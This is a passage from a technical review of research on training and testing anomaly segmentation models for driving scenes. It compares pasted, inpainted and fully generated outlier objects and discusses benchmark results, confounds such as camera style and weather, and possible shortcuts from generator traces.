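For the main experiment, de Jorge and colleagues took the published code of Mask2Anomaly, RPL and RbA and changed only the data used for outlier training. One version had no outlier training, another used pasted COCO objects, and a third used objects inpainted from the names of the same COCO classes. The fourth used 25 inpainted classes that are more likely to appear on a street, such as mattresses, garbage bags, dogs and sheep, along with a few less likely ones such as crocodiles. They edited each Cityscapes image three times with random prompts but kept the number of training steps the same.

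The table gives AP in percent on the real objects of Fishyscapes Lost and Found.

| Detector | No outliers | Pasted COCO objects | Inpainted COCO classes | Inpainted street classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly | 36.8 | 64.5 | 73.0 | 68.8 |
| RPL | 1.6 | 58.4 | 69.2 | 74.2 |
| RbA | 61.0 | 70.9 | 78.9 | 76.7 |

Inpainting the COCO classes instead of pasting them raised AP by 8 to 11 points for all three detectors. FPR95 fell from 13.1% to 9.2% for Mask2Anomaly, from 3.2% to 1.6% for RPL and from 8.7% to 3.3% for RbA. The only unknown objects in the detectors' training data were synthetic, so what they learned from the inpainted ones transfers to real ones.

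The pasted baselines are not equally strong, however. RbA's 70.9% matches its developers' published result for the validation images. But Rai and colleagues reported 69.0% for Mask2Anomaly, and Liu and colleagues reported 70.6% for RPL, 12 points more than de Jorge and colleagues got from the same code. Compared with the published scores, inpainting improves Mask2Anomaly by about four points and does not improve RPL. The RbA comparison is the most trustworthy, and it still shows the full gain of eight points.

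RPL's score without outliers is also suspiciously low. In other papers, ordinary energy scores from networks trained without outliers reach 16% to 31% on these images, so the rise from 1.6% exaggerates the benefit of outlier training.

Accuracy on the known classes hardly changed. RbA's mIoU was 82.3% without outliers and 82.2% with either pasted or inpainted ones. RPL freezes its segmentation network, so its accuracy could not change.

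### Where inpainting did not help

The advantage of inpainting is much less consistent on other test sets. The next table shows how many points of AP each detector gained or lost when the COCO classes were inpainted instead of pasted.

| Test images | Mask2Anomaly | RPL | RbA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | +8.5 | +10.8 | +8.0 |
| Obstacle track | +1.3 | −2.0 | +0.2 |
| RoadAnomaly | −0.9 | +5.0 | −0.5 |
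| SegmentMeIfYouCan Anomaly | −2.6 | −10.3 | −1.7 |
| Static (pasted objects) | −1.3 | +5.5 | +5.4 |

RPL had the largest decline, on the anomaly track, where AP fell from 78.3% to 68.0% and FPR95 rose from 18.1% to 46.8%. Without any outlier training, AP was 53.0%. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that the strong domain shift in these photographs limits the benefit of more realistic training objects, which could explain why AP did not improve but not why it fell by ten points.

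RPL's drop in performance may also have come from its training method. If the inpainted data also replaced the complete COCO photographs in its contrastive loss, most of the unfamiliar scenes were removed from its training. The paper doesn't say whether the photographs were kept. The drop may also be partly chance, because the public validation set for this track has only ten images. The team probably used that set, since the project's code page indicates that they evaluated on image sets distributed with Mask2Anomaly.

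The objects in Static are pasted, so a detector that had learned mainly to recognize pasting should do best there when trained on pasted objects. RPL and RbA instead did about five points better after training on inpainted ones, so paste artifacts can't have been the main thing these two detectors used to find the objects in Static. The result doesn't rule out some reliance on hard edges, because Static blends its objects more carefully than AnomalyMix does.

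The gain on Lost and Found is harder to interpret because inpainting changes several things at once. It softens the edges, matches the light to the scene and removes COCO's camera style. It also replaces photographed objects with generated ones and puts nearly all of them on the road, whereas AnomalyMix puts objects anywhere.

Object position could explain part of the pattern. Every scored object in Lost and Found lies on the ground, while those in the anomaly track may appear anywhere in the image. Placement alone also helped Bikandi and colleagues detect simulated pedestrians. De Jorge and colleagues used POC's region selection only for inpainting. Using it to paste COCO objects only on the road would show how much of the gain comes from placement.

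The camera could also explain the pattern. Lost and Found is the only real test set here with the same camera set-up as Cityscapes, and inpainted objects presumably take on some of the look of the surrounding Cityscapes photograph. Zhang and colleagues' results with redrawn objects have the same ambiguity.

The choice of classes seems to matter less than how the objects are added to the image. Inpainted objects from the 25 street classes beat pasted COCO objects on Lost and Found with every detector, although Mask2Anomaly and RbA did even better with inpainted COCO classes. De Jorge and colleagues say the COCO version does well because it has more variety, and they mention 80 classes. That number is probably a mistake, since COCO's 80 classes include people and cars, which the pasting methods leave out.

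### Inpainted cars in the tests but not in training

De Jorge and colleagues also used POC to make three test sets, inpainting the same 25 street classes into photographs from three driving datasets. As in Fishyscapes, they inserted familiar objects too (cars, buses, bicycles, motorcycles, people and riders), so that being synthetic would not mark an object as unknown.

This control is stricter when more of the inpainted objects are familiar, but the paper doesn't report how many are. If all 31 classes were equally common and covered equal areas, 25 out of every 31 inpainted pixels would be unknown. A detector that marked exactly the inpainted pixels would then reach an AP of 81%, compared with 50% if familiar and unknown objects covered equal areas. The best detectors score about 95% on the Cityscapes version, so they are probably not just detecting inpainting. Separate scores for the inpainted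 cars would test this more directly, but the paper gives only overall results.

The training sets appear to lack this control. Their description lists only unknown classes, so the inpainted training pixels are exactly the unknown ones, just as the pasted pixels are in AnomalyMix. Inpainting removes the hard edge and the foreign camera style, but a network could learn a different shortcut by detecting the texture that the decoder leaves behind, which a person may not notice.

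The results on Lost and Found show that the detector doesn't respond only to traces of inpainting, but it may still rely on them partly. Inpainting cars into the training images and keeping the label "car" would test for this, and the pipeline can already do it.

On the Cityscapes version of the POC test sets, where the test objects are also inpainted, training with inpainted instead of pasted objects closed 51% of the gap between RPL's AP and a perfect score, and 41% of the gap for RbA. On the real objects of Lost and Found, it closed only 26% and 27%. This difference would be expected if the two detectors had learned some generator traces, which help only when the test objects have them too. Mask2Anomaly shows the opposite pattern, with 13% on the inpainted objects and 24% on the real ones.

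Detectors trained on pasted objects also do well on these test sets, with APs between 88% and 94% on the Cityscapes version. They never trained on inpainted images, so they can't have learned to use the generator's texture as a cue. POC is therefore a fairer test for them than for detectors trained on its own images.

Other researchers have since used the pipeline to create test sets. *Panoramic Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2025) inpaints 30 kinds of object into street panoramas to produce 1,000 test images. More than 68% of the objects lie outside the view of an ordinary front camera, where real photographs of unknown objects would be especially laborious to collect.

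### The same objects on unfamiliar streets

The three POC test sets differ mainly in their surroundings. One uses Cityscapes, one uses IDD, which shows Indian roads, and one uses ACDC, which shows fog, rain, snow and night. This separates the difficulty of unusual objects from that of unusual surroundings, which real test sets combine. All the detectors in the table were trained on Cityscapes images, and the values are AP in percent.

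| Detector | Training outliers | Cityscapes | IDD | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly | Pasted | 93.9 | 85.5 | 72.8 |
| Mask2Anomaly | Inpainted | 94.7 | 89.1 | 72.0 |
| RPL | Pasted | 88.4 | 78.7 | 65.4 |
| RPL | Inpainted | 94.3 | 90.0 | 81.2 |
| RbA | Pasted | 92.9 | 85.3 | 32.0 |
| RbA | Inpainted | 95.8 | 89.1 | 61.1 |

Every detector does worse as the streets become less familiar, although the list of unknown objects stays the same. De Jorge and colleagues compared the scores of individual pixels across their test sets and the real ones. Unknown pixels had very high scores on every set, but the scores of known pixels rose on ACDC, RoadAnomaly and the anomaly track, where the domain shift is strongest. The night sky got a particularly high score in one example, and an unusual off-road car did in another.

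Detectors on unfamiliar streets therefore seem to give the unknown object a high score, but they score ordinary things almost as high, so no threshold separates the two. PEBAL's false alarms on the obstacle track fit this explanation.

The table also shows inpainting's largest advantage in the study, on ACDC, where RbA's AP nearly doubled from 32.0% to 61.1% and RPL's rose by 16 points. Both methods lost AP on the anomaly track, whose real photographs also show unfamiliar streets. A generator trace could explain this contrast, since it would be present in every inpainted test object, whatever the weather, but absent from real ones. The similar placement and style of the inpainted objects in training and test images may also contribute. Whatever the cause, a large gain on inpainted test images is weak evidence of a gain on real ones.

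### Naming animals learned from inpainted images

Another experiment measures more directly how well networks learn from inpainted objects. De Jorge and colleagues inpainted the six animal classes of Pascal VOC into Cityscapes, trained segmentation networks to recognize them as new known classes, and tested the networks on real Pascal photographs. For comparison, they trained the same networks on real Pascal images, and on animals that Stable Diffusion had generated without street context and a program had then pasted in.

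The table gives mIoU in percent. The "pasted" column shows the better of two pasting variants. In the last column, the networks trained on unmodified Cityscapes images had to find vehicles and people in the Pascal photographs.

| Network | Animals, real training images | Animals, generated and pasted | Animals, inpainted | Vehicles and people, trained on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ | 80.6 | 28.3 | 30.4 | 42.2 |
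| ConvNeXt | 94.4 | 61.1 | 65.5 | 70.5 |
| Segmenter | 94.8 | 82.0 | 92.4 | 79.9 |

Inpainted training images were nearly as good as real ones for Segmenter, a transformer, with a gap of only 2 points. The gap was 29 points for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, and 50 for DeepLabv3+, an older one for which the inpainted images were close to useless.

Domain shift probably explains much of DeepLabv3+'s gap. The model also performs badly on real vehicles and people after training on real Cityscapes photographs, so its poor performance on animals isn't necessarily due to the generator. For Segmenter, training on inpainted animals transferred better than training on photographed vehicles and people.

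De Jorge and colleagues propose that networks with more general features learn what an animal looks like, while weaker ones overfit to "brittle patterns in generated data". Pretraining may be part of the reason, since DeepLabv3+ was pretrained on a smaller version of ImageNet than ConvNeXt and Segmenter. But it can't explain why ConvNeXt trails Segmenter, because both used the larger version.

This also affects the evidence on pasting, because PEBAL and the detectors from Zhang and colleagues use DeepLabv3+ networks, and a shortcut that hurts them might do less harm in a newer design. The comparison is loose, however, because a network can't use traces of the generator to distinguish a sheep from a cow. A network trained to name the animal is therefore more likely to rely on the animal's appearance than one trained only to separate unknown objects from known ones.

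Inpainting beat pasting with all three networks, by 10 points for Segmenter and by 2 to 4 for the others. Stable Diffusion drew the animals and GSAM labeled them in both cases, so the difference comes from drawing the animals in context. Context affects their edges, lighting, size and position, and also how well they match the prompt. When Stable Diffusion drew without a street scene, a prompt for a dog sometimes produced a collage of many small dogs.

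The team also trained on images with both inpainted animals and inpainted Cityscapes classes, which is close to the control missing from the outlier training. Segmenter's mIoU rose slightly on real animals, from 92.4% to 93.1%, and more on vehicles and people, from 79.1% to 89.6%. ConvNeXt improved on both, while DeepLabv3+ improved on vehicles and people but lost two points on animals. Adding familiar inpainted objects therefore did little harm and would be worth trying in outlier training.

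### Do scores on inpainted objects predict scores on real ones?

*Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (Loiseau, Vu and colleagues, 2023) examined whether inpainted tests could substitute for real ones. It tested 40 public segmentation networks trained only on Cityscapes, from small mobile models to large transformers. For each network, it measured how well entropy and the maximum logit detected unknown objects in inpainted Cityscapes images and in real photographs from SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly track.

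Their pipeline resembles POC but doesn't locate the road. It chooses a random square in the lower three quarters of the image, with sides a quarter to a half of the image height. It fills the square with noise and keeps a clean border around it as context. The model is then prompted to generate one of 42 objects, such as an arcade machine or a zebra. Finally, the pipeline adds some noise and removes it to hide the edge of the square.

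This produced 23,040 images. Loiseau and colleagues also picked out 656 of the most realistic by hand, rejecting those with oversaturated objects or only part of an animal, such as a head. The table gives the correlation across the 40 networks between a metric on inpainted images and the same metric on real ones, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. (The paper's labels for its two precision-recall metrics seem to be swapped. The AP row uses the one whose values fit rare unknown pixels.)

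| Metric | Entropy, selected images | Entropy, all images | Maximum logit, selected images | Maximum logit, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| AUROC | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| AP | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

A network that does well on the inpainted objects usually does well on the real ones, and selecting realistic images makes this prediction more accurate. The average entropy on the unknown objects correlates even more strongly between inpainted and real images, at 0.94 with or without this selection. Realism therefore seems to matter more for how well the metric separates object from background than for how a network reacts to the object.

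A correlation of 0.82 means that the inpainted test accounts for about two thirds of the variation between networks. That is enough to rule out poor candidates but not to choose between two good ones. The correlation also doesn't make the values from the two tests comparable. With entropy, FPR95 ranged from roughly 20% to 45% on the selected inpainted images but reached about 90% on the real photographs, where the streets are unfamiliar as well as the objects.

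Some of the correlation may reflect general quality, since a better network tends to do better at everything. Loiseau and colleagues checked this for weather but report no such baseline for unknown objects. Accuracy on real night photographs correlated at 0.85 with accuracy on generated night images, but at only 0.39 with accuracy on ordinary Cityscapes images. Eight of the 40 networks are also versions of one design, SegFormer, so they are not 40 independent cases.

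To test whether the networks react to inpainting itself, the POC experiments included inpainted cars. The networks' responses to these were close to those for real cars and far from those for inpainted unknown objects. So the generator's traces alone don't make an ordinary segmentation network respond as it does to an unknown object. But none of the 40 networks was trained on outliers, and training on inpainted unknown objects could teach a network to react to those traces. The correlations therefore can't be assumed to hold for detectors trained on POC images.

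Loiseau and colleagues also trained RbA on their images. They call the test set the anomaly track, but it is probably RoadAnomaly, because RbA's starting values match those that de Jorge and colleagues report for that dataset.

| Training outliers | AP, smaller network | FPR95 | AP, larger network | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4 | 11.8 | 79.6 | 15.0 |
| Pasted COCO objects | 85.3 | 8.5 | 88.7 | 8.2 |
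| Inpainted, selected | 84.9 | 8.1 | 88.0 | 7.9 |
| Inpainted, all | 84.8 | 8.2 | 88.6 | 8.3 |

Inpainted and pasted objects were about equally useful, which agrees with de Jorge and colleagues' result for RbA on RoadAnomaly. Selecting the most realistic images made no clear difference either. Loiseau and colleagues conclude that training, unlike testing, doesn't require much realism, and that this is why simple pasting works. The selected set was 35 times smaller, though, so better images may have made up for the smaller number.

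POC restores the original street around each object, so only the object carries the generator's texture. Loiseau and colleagues instead paste back the whole redrawn square, including the new road or wall around the object, and mark only the object as unknown. If the rest of the square keeps its known labels in training, a network that takes the shortcut of flagging everything the generator drew would be penalized. RbA did no better with these images than with pasted objects, but a test on Lost and Found, where POC's advantage was largest, would be more informative.

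## Generated objects with matched lighting, placement and weather

POC changes only one object in a street photograph. Three other methods change more. DiffEEL generates objects and uses a program to set their position, size and lighting. ClimaDrive generates whole driving scenes in different weather and then inpaints unknown objects into them. The third method redraws the street and the unknown object together. All three improve detection of real unknown objects, but each changes several things at once, so the gain could come from realism, more varied objects or more varied weather.

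### DiffEEL: generated objects, carefully pasted

Xia and colleagues describe DiffEEL in *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios*. Stable Diffusion generates an object from a prompt, such as one for a dog in the wild. A second network cuts out the most prominent object in the picture. A harmonization program then searches a Cityscapes image for a suitable position and adjusts the object's size and illumination to match.

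DiffEEL is closer to careful pasting than to inpainting. Its last step uses the AnomalyMix formula with a mask of zeros and ones, so the object still has a hard outline, and no step in the description adds a shadow.

The training set has 44,500 objects, of which 25,051 are generated and 19,449 come from COCO. The harmonization program handles both kinds. Xia and colleagues started from RPL without its contrastive loss and added their changes one at a time. The table gives AP and FPR95 in percent. ComsAmy is their own test set of internet photographs.

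| Version | Lost and Found, AP | FPR95 | RoadAnomaly, AP | FPR95 | ComsAmy, AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pasting | 66.7 | 3.7 | 67.7 | 25.7 | 59.4 | 50.7 |
| New training images | 71.0 | 1.7 | 67.7 | 24.8 | 63.9 | 43.0 |
| Also a new anomaly score | 75.5 | 1.6 | 68.3 | 21.2 | 66.0 | 39.8 |
| Also a new loss | 77.9 | 1.1 | 74.2 | 16.7 | 66.1 | 38.8 |

The new images raised AP by about four points on Lost and Found and on ComsAmy, but did not improve it on RoadAnomaly. The paper gives an overall gain of 6.1 points, but the average of its columns rises by only 2.9.

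The ablation lists 44,500 objects for every row above. However, the first row's scores on Lost and Found and ComsAmy match those the paper reports for the published RPL model, and the paper says elsewhere that RPL used 46,751 objects. If the first row is that model, its training may also differ from the other rows in other ways.

Changing only the anomaly score helped as much on Lost and Found as changing the images. The new score adds entropy to energy. Pixels of a familiar object in poor light may have low logits for every class, which gives them high energy, but one class's logit may still be clearly higher than the rest, which keeps their entropy low. Adding entropy therefore makes these pixels look less anomalous than energy alone would.

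The complete method also improved with more objects. With 11,125 objects, it reached an AP of 72.9% on Lost and Found, 65.7% on RoadAnomaly and 62.3% on ComsAmy. Using all 44,500 raised these values by 4.9, 8.5 and 3.8 points. More objects also means more variety, and a generator can produce objects that COCO lacks, so variety could account for much of the gain from the new images. Two missing experiments would help separate the effects, one training on harmonized COCO objects alone and the other pasting the generated objects at random without harmonizing them.

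On the benchmarks' test images, the complete method outperforms RPL with its contrastive loss almost entirely on Lost and Found, where its AP is 71.4% against RPL's 55.4%. It is slightly better on the anomaly track (84.1% against 83.5%) and slightly worse on the obstacle track (84.5% against 85.9%). Redrawn COCO objects and POC's inpainted objects also helped most on Lost and Found, whose camera matches that of Cityscapes.

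### ComsAmy and real bad weather

ComsAmy has 468 photographs, 250 taken in clear weather and 218 in rain, fog, snow, sandstorms or darkness, and they show 48 types of unknown object. An object counts as unknown only if it belongs to no Cityscapes class, could get in the vehicle's way and is big or heavy enough to matter in a collision. A billboard beside the road meets only the first condition, so it is excluded from the evaluation.

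RPL's AP is 65.4% in clear weather and 49.7% in bad weather. With DiffEEL, it rises to 72.5% and 54.7%, but the gap between clear and bad weather grows slightly, from 16 to 18 points. This is unsurprising, because Cityscapes has no storms, and DiffEEL changes the objects in its images but not the streets.

### ClimaDrive: new streets, then new objects

In *ClimaOoD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to add the missing weather. Their pipeline, ClimaDrive, starts from a label map, which gives the class of every pixel in a street scene from BDD100K, the American driving dataset. Stable Diffusion draws a new street from the map and a text prompt. An added network, ControlNet, makes the picture follow the map, so the road and the cars stay in place while the prompt sets the weather, time of day and type of scene.

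A component called AnomPlacer then decides where to put unknown objects. It finds the drivable area, samples 64 candidate boxes there and scales them by perspective. On a flat road, an object's height in the image is

$$h = \frac{\text{object height}}{\text{camera height}} \times (\text{distance of its base below the horizon})$$

With a camera 1.25 meters above the road, a crate half a meter tall is 80 pixels high if its base is 200 pixels below the horizon, but only 20 if its base is 50 pixels below. ClimaDrive uses a simpler rule in which a box's height depends only on its vertical position, so a sofa and a small dog in the same place would get boxes of equal height.

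A detection network learns to predict such boxes, and a diffusion model fills each one with an object, using a prompt that also describes the scene. A segmentation program then outlines the object. The resulting dataset, ClimaOoD, has 10,230 training images with six kinds of weather, six kinds of scene and 93 types of unknown object. Liu, Li and colleagues selected their 1,200 test images from this training set, so results on them are not a fair measure of a detector trained on the whole set.

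The table covers four detectors tested on real objects. Each cell shows a detector's AP in percent, first with its original training data and then after retraining with ClimaOoD.

| Detector | Lost and Found | RoadAnomaly | Anomaly track | Obstacle track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 78.3 → 81.3 | 88.6 → 90.5 | 89.4 → 91.3 | 98.4 → 98.0 |
| RPL | 70.6 → 75.9 | 71.6 → 78.9 | 88.5 → 91.1 | 96.7 → 97.5 |
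| Mask2Anomaly | 69.5 → 74.2 | 80.1 → 83.7 | 95.5 → 95.0 | 92.8 → 95.3 |
| UNO | 74.5 → 80.1 | 87.2 → 89.8 | 90.3 → 92.0 | 80.1 → 84.4 |

AP and FPR95 each improved in 14 of the 16 comparisons. Gains were steadiest on Lost and Found, at between three and six points. RPL's starting values for the two tracks are close to its published validation results, so the scores for those tracks seem to come from their small validation sets.

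The original data may not consist only of pasted objects, since Liu, Li and colleagues describe it in their ablation as copy-paste and text-to-image data. For RPL and Mask2Anomaly, the starting values agree with published results for pasted COCO objects, so those rows probably compare ClimaOoD with pasting. But RbA starts at 78.3% on Lost and Found, far above its published 70.8% and close to the 78.9% it reached with POC's inpainted objects.

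The ablation partly separates the effect of weather from that of realism. It compares three training sets of equal size: the original data, only clear city scenes from ClimaOoD, and ClimaOoD scenes of every kind. On the anomaly track, RbA's AP was 89.4%, 90.2% and 91.3%, while RPL's was 88.5%, 89.8% and 91.1%. Clear city scenes therefore brought a little under half of the gain, and other weather and scene types brought the rest. But the differences are only one or two points, and the track probably has just ten images. The clear scenes also differ from the original data in street layout and objects, so their share of the gain doesn't measure realism alone.

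The generated weather may also be too easy. When Liu, Li and colleagues ran the published RPL detector on their test images, bad weather lowered its AP by one to two points in each type of scene. On the real photographs in ComsAmy, the drop was 16 points. The real photographs also differ in their objects and places, but a gap this large suggests that generated rain and snow leave out much of what confuses a detector in a real storm.

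### Drawing the street and the object in one step

*Generalize or Detect?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses the false alarms that detectors trained on pasted outliers raise on unfamiliar streets and on familiar objects with an unusual look, such as an oddly painted car. Training on varied weather without unknown objects may cause the opposite problem, making the model less sensitive to everything unfamiliar. Gao, Li and colleagues therefore trained on images that show both known and unknown objects in unfamiliar weather.

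They paste the object's label instead of its pixels. A program takes the outline of, say, a sofa from ADE20K and places it in the label map of a Cityscapes street. A generator $G$ then draws the entire image from the altered map and a text prompt $t$:

$$x_{\text{new}} = G(y_{\text{street}} \oplus y_{\text{sofa}},\; t)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means the sofa's labels replace the street's labels inside the outline. The generator is Stable Diffusion with a ControlNet trained on ADE20K, which has labels for sofas as well as roads. The prompt names one of 100 cities, a kind of weather, day or night, and the object lying on the road. The generator draws the sofa and the street together, so the sofa has no cut edge around it and has the same camera style as the street.

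The loss compares anomaly scores instead of pushing each one toward a fixed value. For Gao and colleagues' DeepLabv3+ network, its two main terms are

$$\max\big(0,\,10-(s_{\text{unknown}}-s_{\text{real}})\big) + \max\big(0,\,5-(s_{\text{unknown}}-s_{\text{redrawn}})\big)$$

where $s_{\text{real}}$ is the score of a known pixel in a Cityscapes photograph and $s_{\text{redrawn}}$ that of a known pixel in a generated image. Suppose ordinary road scores 2, generated snowy road scores 6 and a sofa scores 9. The two terms are then 3 and 2. A network that raised the scores of the snow and the sofa by the same amount would reduce the first term but not the second. A third term is meant to keep the scores of known things similar in the original and redrawn versions of the same street.

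The complete method also continues to use AnomalyMix, so its unknown objects include both pasted and generated ones.

### Failed objects and wrong labels

Generators sometimes draw bare asphalt or a car where the label map has a sofa. Either error would train the detector to flag something ordinary. In a related project, *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) replaced familiar objects by inpainting and found 1,307 cars that the generator had redrawn as cars. If such a car were labeled "unknown", it would train the detector to look for traces of the insertion, as would a COCO car that AnomalyMix's filter misses.

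Gao and colleagues use a segmentation program to outline the object that actually appears in each image, and reject the image if this outline overlaps too little with the intended one. They also reject objects about which an existing street segmentation network is very certain, since these are probably familiar things. However, this second check may also discard a strange object that the network confidently mistakes for road, which would be a particularly useful training example.

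Some errors remain in the known parts of the image, for example where the generator paints a wall over distant trees. To limit their effect, Gao and colleagues rank the known pixels of the generated images by segmentation loss and train only on the 80% with the lowest loss, because a very high loss often means the label is wrong. It can also mean the pixel is hard to classify, so this step discards some good examples.

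Without this selection, AP fell from 36.1% to 20.2% on MUAD, a simulated driving dataset, and from 82.4% to 78.0% on ACDC-POC, the POC test set with fog, rain, snow and night scenes. Accuracy on the known classes hardly changed, which is odd because the selection acts only on the loss for those classes. Wrong labels may degrade the features used for the anomaly score more than the choice between classes.

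Selection can't repair a wrongly drawn unknown object, because it leaves the regions containing unknown objects alone. The remaining failures are mostly distant scenery, small objects and anything with writing on it. Small objects matter most, because real obstacles on the road are often small in the image.

### Comparison with pasting and inpainting

To test the images separately from the new loss, Gao and colleagues trained Mask2Anomaly with its usual method and changed only the outlier data. The table gives AP in percent and includes POC's results for inpainted COCO classes. (The paper seems to have swapped the names of two POC versions. The table follows POC's own naming.)

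| Test images | Pasted COCO objects | Inpainted objects (POC) | Street and object redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 69.4 | 73.0 | 76.6 |
| RoadAnomaly | 79.7 | 78.0 | 85.5 |
| Anomaly track, validation | 94.5 | 92.1 | 98.0 |
| Obstacle track, validation | 88.6 | 96.0 | 89.8 |
| ACDC-POC (inpainted objects) | 73.8 | 72.0 | 86.2 |
| Static (pasted objects) | 90.5 | 87.0 | 85.7 |

Redrawn scenes beat pasting on all four sets of real objects, though not on every measure. FPR95 on RoadAnomaly worsened from 13.5% to 22.4%. The obstacle track results are hard to compare across papers. For Mask2Anomaly trained on pasted COCO objects, this paper lists an AP of 88.6%, *ClimaOoD* lists 92.8%, and the POC experiments gave 94.8%. This 6.2-point spread is larger than most of the gains these papers report on that track.

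Static is the only test set in the table with pasted objects, and the only one on which training with pasted objects gives the best result. Mask2Anomaly may have learned some paste artifacts, but the COCO objects also resemble those in Static, which could also explain the result.

RPL, however, performed worse with redrawn scenes than with its usual outliers. On the anomaly track's validation images, its AP fell from 88.6% to 83.5% and its FPR95 rose from 7.2% to 23.9%. Gao and colleagues point out that RPL learns from the predictions of a frozen Cityscapes network, which are unreliable on a generated snowy street. When they replaced RPL's training method with their own, AP on the same images rose to 93.8%.

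Gao and colleagues ran another ablation that separates the effects of new streets and new objects better than the experiments with DiffEEL or ClimaOoD. They trained a Mask2Former network with their own method and tested it on RoadAnomaly.

| Generated training images | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Objects inpainted into real streets | 83.7 | 10.3 |
| A mixture of those and redrawn streets | 87.6 | 9.3 |
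| Objects inpainted into redrawn streets | 89.1 | 8.2 |
| Street and object drawn in one step | 90.2 | 7.5 |

Adding redrawn streets accounts for 4 of the 6.5 points gained in AP on RoadAnomaly. Drawing the street and the object in one step should give the most coherent image, but it adds only about one point over inpainting the object afterwards. Variety in weather and place seems to have mattered more here than how well the object fits its surroundings, though RoadAnomaly favors such variety because it includes many unfamiliar places.

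### Traces left by the generator

A detector trained with generated objects instead of pasted ones can learn a different shortcut. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which compresses a picture and decodes it again, removes some of the camera's fine noise. If only the unknown objects have passed through the decoder, the detector can find them by looking for missing noise. It might then miss a real mattress, which has the same noise as the road around it.

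In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) studied programs that classify whole images as real or edited. Ordinary inpainting sends the entire picture through the autoencoder, including the parts it is not meant to change, so they tested the object and the background separately. The table shows how often one of these programs, Corvi2023, classified each kind of image as fake.

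| Image | Called fake |
|---|---|
| Real photograph | 1% |
| Real photograph passed through the autoencoder | 91% |
| Inpainted image | 89% |
| Inpainted image with the real object put back | 88% |
| Inpainted image with the real background put back | 11% |

The program reacted almost entirely to the decoded background rather than the generated object, which is a clear case of a shortcut in a similar task. Cityscapes supplies 12,041 of the benchmark's 30,000 scenes.

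POC restores the original background, which removes the trace that Corvi2023 relied on, but the object still comes from the decoder. When Nebioglu and colleagues showed the programs only the inpainted region, Corvi2023 was right about 75% of the time and another program 87%, whether or not the background had been restored. The object therefore still contains a usable trace. Outlier training may even make this trace easier to learn, because it labels every generated pixel, whereas these programs mostly learn from one label per image.

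The three systems differ in how closely such a trace would match the label "unknown":

| System | Known pixels | Unknown pixels |
|---|---|---|
| DiffEEL | Camera | Generator or COCO camera, then harmonization |
| ClimaDrive | Generator | Generator, in a second step |
| Redrawn scenes | Camera or generator | Generator, or COCO camera with AnomalyMix |

In DiffEEL, some unknown objects come from COCO, so not all of them carry the generator's texture. However, the harmonization program alters every unknown object and no known pixels, so a model could learn to detect traces of harmonization instead of unknown objects.

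ClimaDrive also generates its known cars and roads, which should make the decoder's texture less useful as a cue. The second step could still leave a local difference. According to *Order within Chaos* (2026), when a diffusion model fills a region, the generated content has less fine-scale variation than original content that has only passed through the autoencoder, and there is a seam where the two meet. The difference may be smaller in ClimaDrive than in a real photograph because the surroundings are also generated.

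When the street and the object are generated in a single step, the same image contains generated pixels with both labels. A network that flagged every generated pixel would have a high loss, because the sofa must score higher than the generated road. POC's outlier training appears to lack this control. The control may also explain part of the four-point gain from adding redrawn streets, since those streets were the first generated pixels in that experiment with known-class labels.

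The results on ACDC-POC partly test whether a detector has learned Stable Diffusion's traces, because Stable Diffusion drew the unknown objects in those test images. A detector that had learned the traces should have an advantage. But training on POC's objects instead of pasted ones did not help Mask2Anomaly on ACDC-POC, even though POC had made both the training and the test objects. Training on redrawn scenes raised its AP by 12 points. Mask2Anomaly's gain on ACDC-POC therefore probably comes from training on varied weather.

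None of the three papers directly tests whether its detectors react to generator traces. A version of the pasted-car test could do this by passing a car through the autoencoder and putting it back into its original photograph. Researchers could also pass random parts of the training images through the autoencoder and keep the known labels, so that decoded texture no longer identifies an unknown object. This would take much less computation than generating new scenes, though it would not reproduce every trace of diffusion.

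### Does a better generator help?

Newer generators produce better-looking images, but none of the studies comparing generators seems to have trained the same outlier detector on objects from several of them.

Liu, Li and colleagues tried three versions of Stable Diffusion in ClimaDrive and compared uncertainty scores on the generated images with those on real unknown objects. With entropy as the score, the correlation was 0.72 for version 1.5, 0.86 for version 2 and 0.88 for the much larger SDXL. They chose version 2 because it needs about 40% less computation than SDXL.

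When Loiseau and colleagues generated weather without unknown objects, the larger model helped only in some conditions. Switching from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to SDXL raised the correlation between their 40 networks' accuracy on generated images and on real ones from 0.77 to 0.89 for fog and from 0.71 to 0.93 for Indian streets, but lowered it slightly for snow and night. A physics-based fog simulator reached 0.82.

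More realistic generators may also still leave traces, but different ones. Nebioglu and colleagues trained a classifier on a mixture of ordinary inpainted images and images with the real background restored. Its accuracy was 69.4% on images from the inpainting models it had trained on but 58.6% on images from a new one, so much of what it had learned did not apply to the new model's images. Because traces differ between generators, using several to make the training objects might weaken the shortcut, as mixing several kinds of edge did in the kitchen experiments.

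## Inpainted outliers for object detectors

A segmentation model gives every pixel an anomaly score, so even if it badly misjudges a mattress on the road, the mattress's pixels still have scores that can be compared with a threshold. An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. If it draws no box around the mattress, the rest of the driving system has no sign that anything is there.

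### Why detectors treat unknown objects as background

Ordinary training encourages this failure. Many detectors first propose regions that may contain an object and then classify them. When the classifier is trained, a proposed region counts as background unless it overlaps a labeled object by at least half. Street photographs contain trash cans, strollers and other things that nobody labeled, so the detector learns to classify them as background.

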